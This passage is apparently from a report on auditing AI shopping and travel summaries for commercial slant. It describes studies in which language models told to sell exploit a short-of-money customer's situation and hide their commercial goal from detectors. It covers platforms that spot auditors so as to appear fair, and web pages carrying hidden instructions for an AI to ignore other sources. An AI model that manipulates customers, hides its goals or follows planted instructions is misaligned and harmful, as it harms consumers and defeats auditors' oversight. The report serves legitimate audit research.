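The simulation then produces a plain message about the same package, giving only its price, commission rate and extras. Another language model plays the traveler. It reads each message and rates how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy the message is, and how risky and urgent the purchase feels. A fixed formula takes what the package is worth to the traveler, subtracts the price, and adds

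(0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) × budget.

This adjustment can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction. The traveler accepts if the total reaches a required share of the budget.

For example, a traveler with a $2,000 budget wants to gain at least $200 from a trip, and a package is worth $150 more than its price. After the plain message, the traveler rates trust at 0.9 and everything else at zero, which adds $27. The total is $177, so the traveler declines. The sales message also raises perceived fit to 0.5, which adds another $30. The total is then $207, so the traveler accepts the same package.

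An ordinary sales test would record only the extra booking. TourMart keeps the traveler and the package the same, so it can show that the message caused the booking. The trip is still worth more to this traveler than it costs, but the gain is $50 less than they wanted. Liu's main result is a count of changed decisions and doesn't measure how much travelers lose by them.

Liu compared 143 pairs of messages, each with a sales message and a plain one. When Alibaba's Qwen 14B played the traveler, it accepted 56.64% of the time after the sales message and 48.95% after the plain one, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. Twelve decisions changed from no to yes and one changed from yes to no. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 3.50 points, based on only five changed decisions. In a larger sample of 270 pairs, the difference was 2.96 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

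The simulation included only close calls, where a message could plausibly change the decision. If a fifth of a site's travelers faced close calls and the rest never changed their minds, the 7.69 points would fall to about 1.5 points across all travelers. TourMart also takes the recommended package as given, so it doesn't measure any harm from recommending the wrong one. Wrong recommendations were the main problem in the sponsored-flight experiments.

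The effect may not come from the commission either. The sales message differed from the plain one in length and style, and the plain one disclosed the commission rate. Liu also set up an assistant told to maximize travelers' welfare, but left it out of this comparison. If its messages raised acceptance just as much, lively writing would be the cause. The commission-driven assistant was also bad at selling, since Liu's software classed 55.9% of its messages as refusals or hedges, well above the study's limit of 20%.

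TourMart is more useful as a method than as an estimate of what booking sites do. An auditor could show real people the same hotel with either the platform's actual text or a neutral text of the same length, and see how many change their minds.

### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | What it can show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries and reviews | Support, proportion and missing hazards | Anyone |
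| Experiments with recruited readers | Whether a summary leads to worse choices | Anyone who can pay for them |
| Prompts, thresholds and rejected drafts | Why a summary leans one way | The platform |
| Logs of summaries, purchases and returns | What happened to the people who read each summary | The platform |
| Randomized tests on the live site | How many sales and regrets a slant causes | The platform |

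Which? found the omissions in Tripadvisor's summaries using only public pages. Chat assistants are harder to audit because their answers vary. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 117 real shopping questions, three times each. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question had 17.8% of their products in common. At that rate, two lists of five products would share only one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

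A single answer that favors a sponsor is therefore weak evidence of slant. Suppose an assistant named a blender in 30% of its answers before a sponsorship deal, and an auditor wants to know whether the deal has raised that to 40%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for repeat customers, the auditor needs about 360 answers from before the deal and 360 from after.

An audit meant to show what consumers see should collect summaries from the version consumers use, even though it would be more convenient to use an API, which lets software send questions to a model directly. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, the answers shared only 12.0% of the web domains they displayed as sources. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, since repeating a question on the same website produced overlaps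 of only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini.

An outsider may not be able to tell why an assistant pushes a product, even with a complete record of its conversations. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as customer-service assistants in 540 situations, each with two options. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told it to sell the other. In one case, a customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. At first, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

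Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognize sales pitches that exploit a customer's situation. It was right 79% of the time when it had only the reply and 83% of the time when it also had the customer's message. Half of the pitches in that test were exploitative. If only 50 in 1,000 were, and the software was still right 83% of the time on both kinds, it would catch about 42 of them but wrongly flag about 160 others, so a person would have to check what it flagged.

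The software was much worse at telling whether a business had ordered the pitch. When the business also told the model to hide its goal, and the software hadn't been trained on that model, it could pick the ordered pitch from a pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the software on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised its accuracy to 84%, so examples of real prompts would help an auditor. Jiang and colleagues suggest the simpler solution of making businesses register the commercial goals they give their assistants.

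European researchers may soon have better access to data from ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which means OpenAI must undergo independent audits and share data with researchers. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). The designation doesn't cover the summaries on a hotel site.

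### Summaries that change with the reader or the date

An auditor can test personalized summaries by creating pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect. Jiang and colleagues did this with messages in which one customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and another wrote that money was not an issue. Telling nine open models to sell increased their use of the customer's situation as a sales argument by 10.4 percentage points more for the first customer than for the second. Two newer OpenAI models showed no such targeting. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

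A couple may not need to know about the playground, but both couples and families should learn about the loose railing, so the auditor should apply the same four tests to each version. This soon becomes a large job, because five yes-or-no traits produce 32 kinds of reader, and checking 100 hotels three times for each kind would mean collecting 9,600 summaries.

A platform can also change its summaries after an audit. If it updates them monthly, as Tripadvisor does, a clean result in March is weak evidence about July. If a site slants its summaries for three months of the year, one check on a random date has a 25% chance of falling in those months. With four independent random checks, the chance that at least one does is 68%. The auditor should save the reviews along with each summary, since people may later edit or delete the reviews.

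### Platforms that recognize the auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform under outside pressure only has to appear fair. For example, if an account has no bookings but opens hundreds of hotel pages, a travel platform might conclude that it belongs to an auditor and show it more careful summaries.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reviews several defenses. An auditor can compare the platform's answers with what it already knows or with an independent source, such as screenshots from ordinary customers. It can also hide the cases it is testing in a larger set, perhaps by requesting 5,000 summaries to check 50. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used fresh browser profiles and household internet connections in the Netherlands, without logging in. These steps make an auditor harder to spot, but a logged-out visitor can't see what a platform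 shows to logged-in customers.

A platform could also prove cryptographically that it had followed a particular policy without revealing the policy. As in the persuasion example, this could earn readers' trust even if the policy were slanted. But such proofs require the platform's cooperation and are not yet widely used.

A platform may work with a dishonest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers this case and proposes comparing each auditor's new reports with that auditor's own past ones, because comparing auditors with one another could penalize an honest one whose results are merely unusual.

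Publishing the exact test also lets a platform tailor its summaries to pass. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models an auditor who announces a score and a limit, and a platform that then chooses the most profitable content within that limit. If the auditor limited positive wording, a hotel site could change "spotless" to "clean" and still omit reports of food poisoning. A score that treats different wordings of the same claim alike would prevent this. The auditor could also publish the standard but keep secret which hotels and dates it will check.

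### How large a penalty has to be

To make a slant unprofitable, the penalty must exceed the platform's gain divided by the chance of catching it. Suppose a slant brings a platform 300,000 extra sales at $10 commission each, for a gain of $3 million. If regulators catch one such case in ten, the penalty must exceed $30 million, because a penalty of exactly that amount would cost the platform $3 million on average and only cancel the gain.

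| Chance of catching the platform | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60 million |
| 10% | $30 million |
| 25% | $12 million |
| 50% | $6 million |
| 100% | $3 million |

Four independent checks, each with a 10% chance of catching the platform, would together catch it 34% of the time and reduce the penalty needed to deter a $3 million gain to about $8.7 million. Fashion Nova's $4.2 million settlement over hidden reviews would deter the same gain only if the chance of getting caught were above 71%.

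Other costs also reduce the fine needed to deter slanting. If each extra sale costs the platform $4 in refunds and lost customers, its gain is $1.8 million, and the fine needed at a 10% chance of being caught falls to $18 million. If being caught also brings bad publicity that costs the platform $5 million, the fine could be $5 million smaller.

False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter slanting, because a platform gains less from honesty if it may be penalized anyway. If regulators catch 10% of slanted platforms but also penalize 2% of honest ones, the penalty must exceed $3 million divided by 8%, or $37.5 million. A looser test that caught 30% of slanted platforms but penalized 25% of honest ones would raise that minimum to $60 million. A looser test lowers the necessary penalty only if it increases the detection rate by more than the false accusation rate.

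### Why better sources don't guarantee a fair summary

An accurate summary also needs reliable sources. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a way to reward sources for honesty when nobody knows the right answer. In its example, a tourist asks what to do in Paris. Three web pages warn of a severe storm, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions for the AI to ignore everything else.

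The method splits the sources into two random groups. A language model summarizes one group, breaks the summary into separate claims, and checks whether each source in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. It then repeats the process with the groups reversed, so no source can influence the claims it is checked against.

Each source's score is how often it agrees with other sources about the same claim, minus how often they would agree by chance. The method estimates chance agreement by comparing the sources' positions on different claims. Suppose half the claims are true and two careful sources each judge 90% of them correctly. They agree on the same claim 82% of the time and on unrelated claims 50% of the time, for a score of 0.32. A source that supports every claim agrees with a careful one 50% of the time whether the claims are the same or unrelated, so it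 scores zero. The system drops sources that score below a cutoff, 0.06 in the main tests, and writes a new summary from the rest.

Under the paper's assumptions, and with enough claims, honest research gives a source the best chance of inclusion. In tests where most sources were reliable but one page was deceptive and another contained hidden instructions, the method raised the share of correct answers from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set of questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another. It cost about $0.07 per question. A language model wrote the test sources, so real web pages could be harder to sort.

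The method suits customer reviews less well. It assumes that sources make their mistakes independently, but paid reviewers may all praise the same features and so corroborate one another. It also favors sources that address many claims. A short review that mentions only the loose railing might address one claim in ten. Its expected score would then fall from 0.32 to 0.032, which is below the cutoff, and the system could drop its warning along with the spam.

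Jiang, Feng and Mehta also assume that whoever runs the system wants correct summaries. The scores give a hotel or reviewer a reason to be honest, but the platform still chooses the cutoff and writes the final prompt. The platform could remove every fake review, then tell the model to mention only what guests enjoyed.
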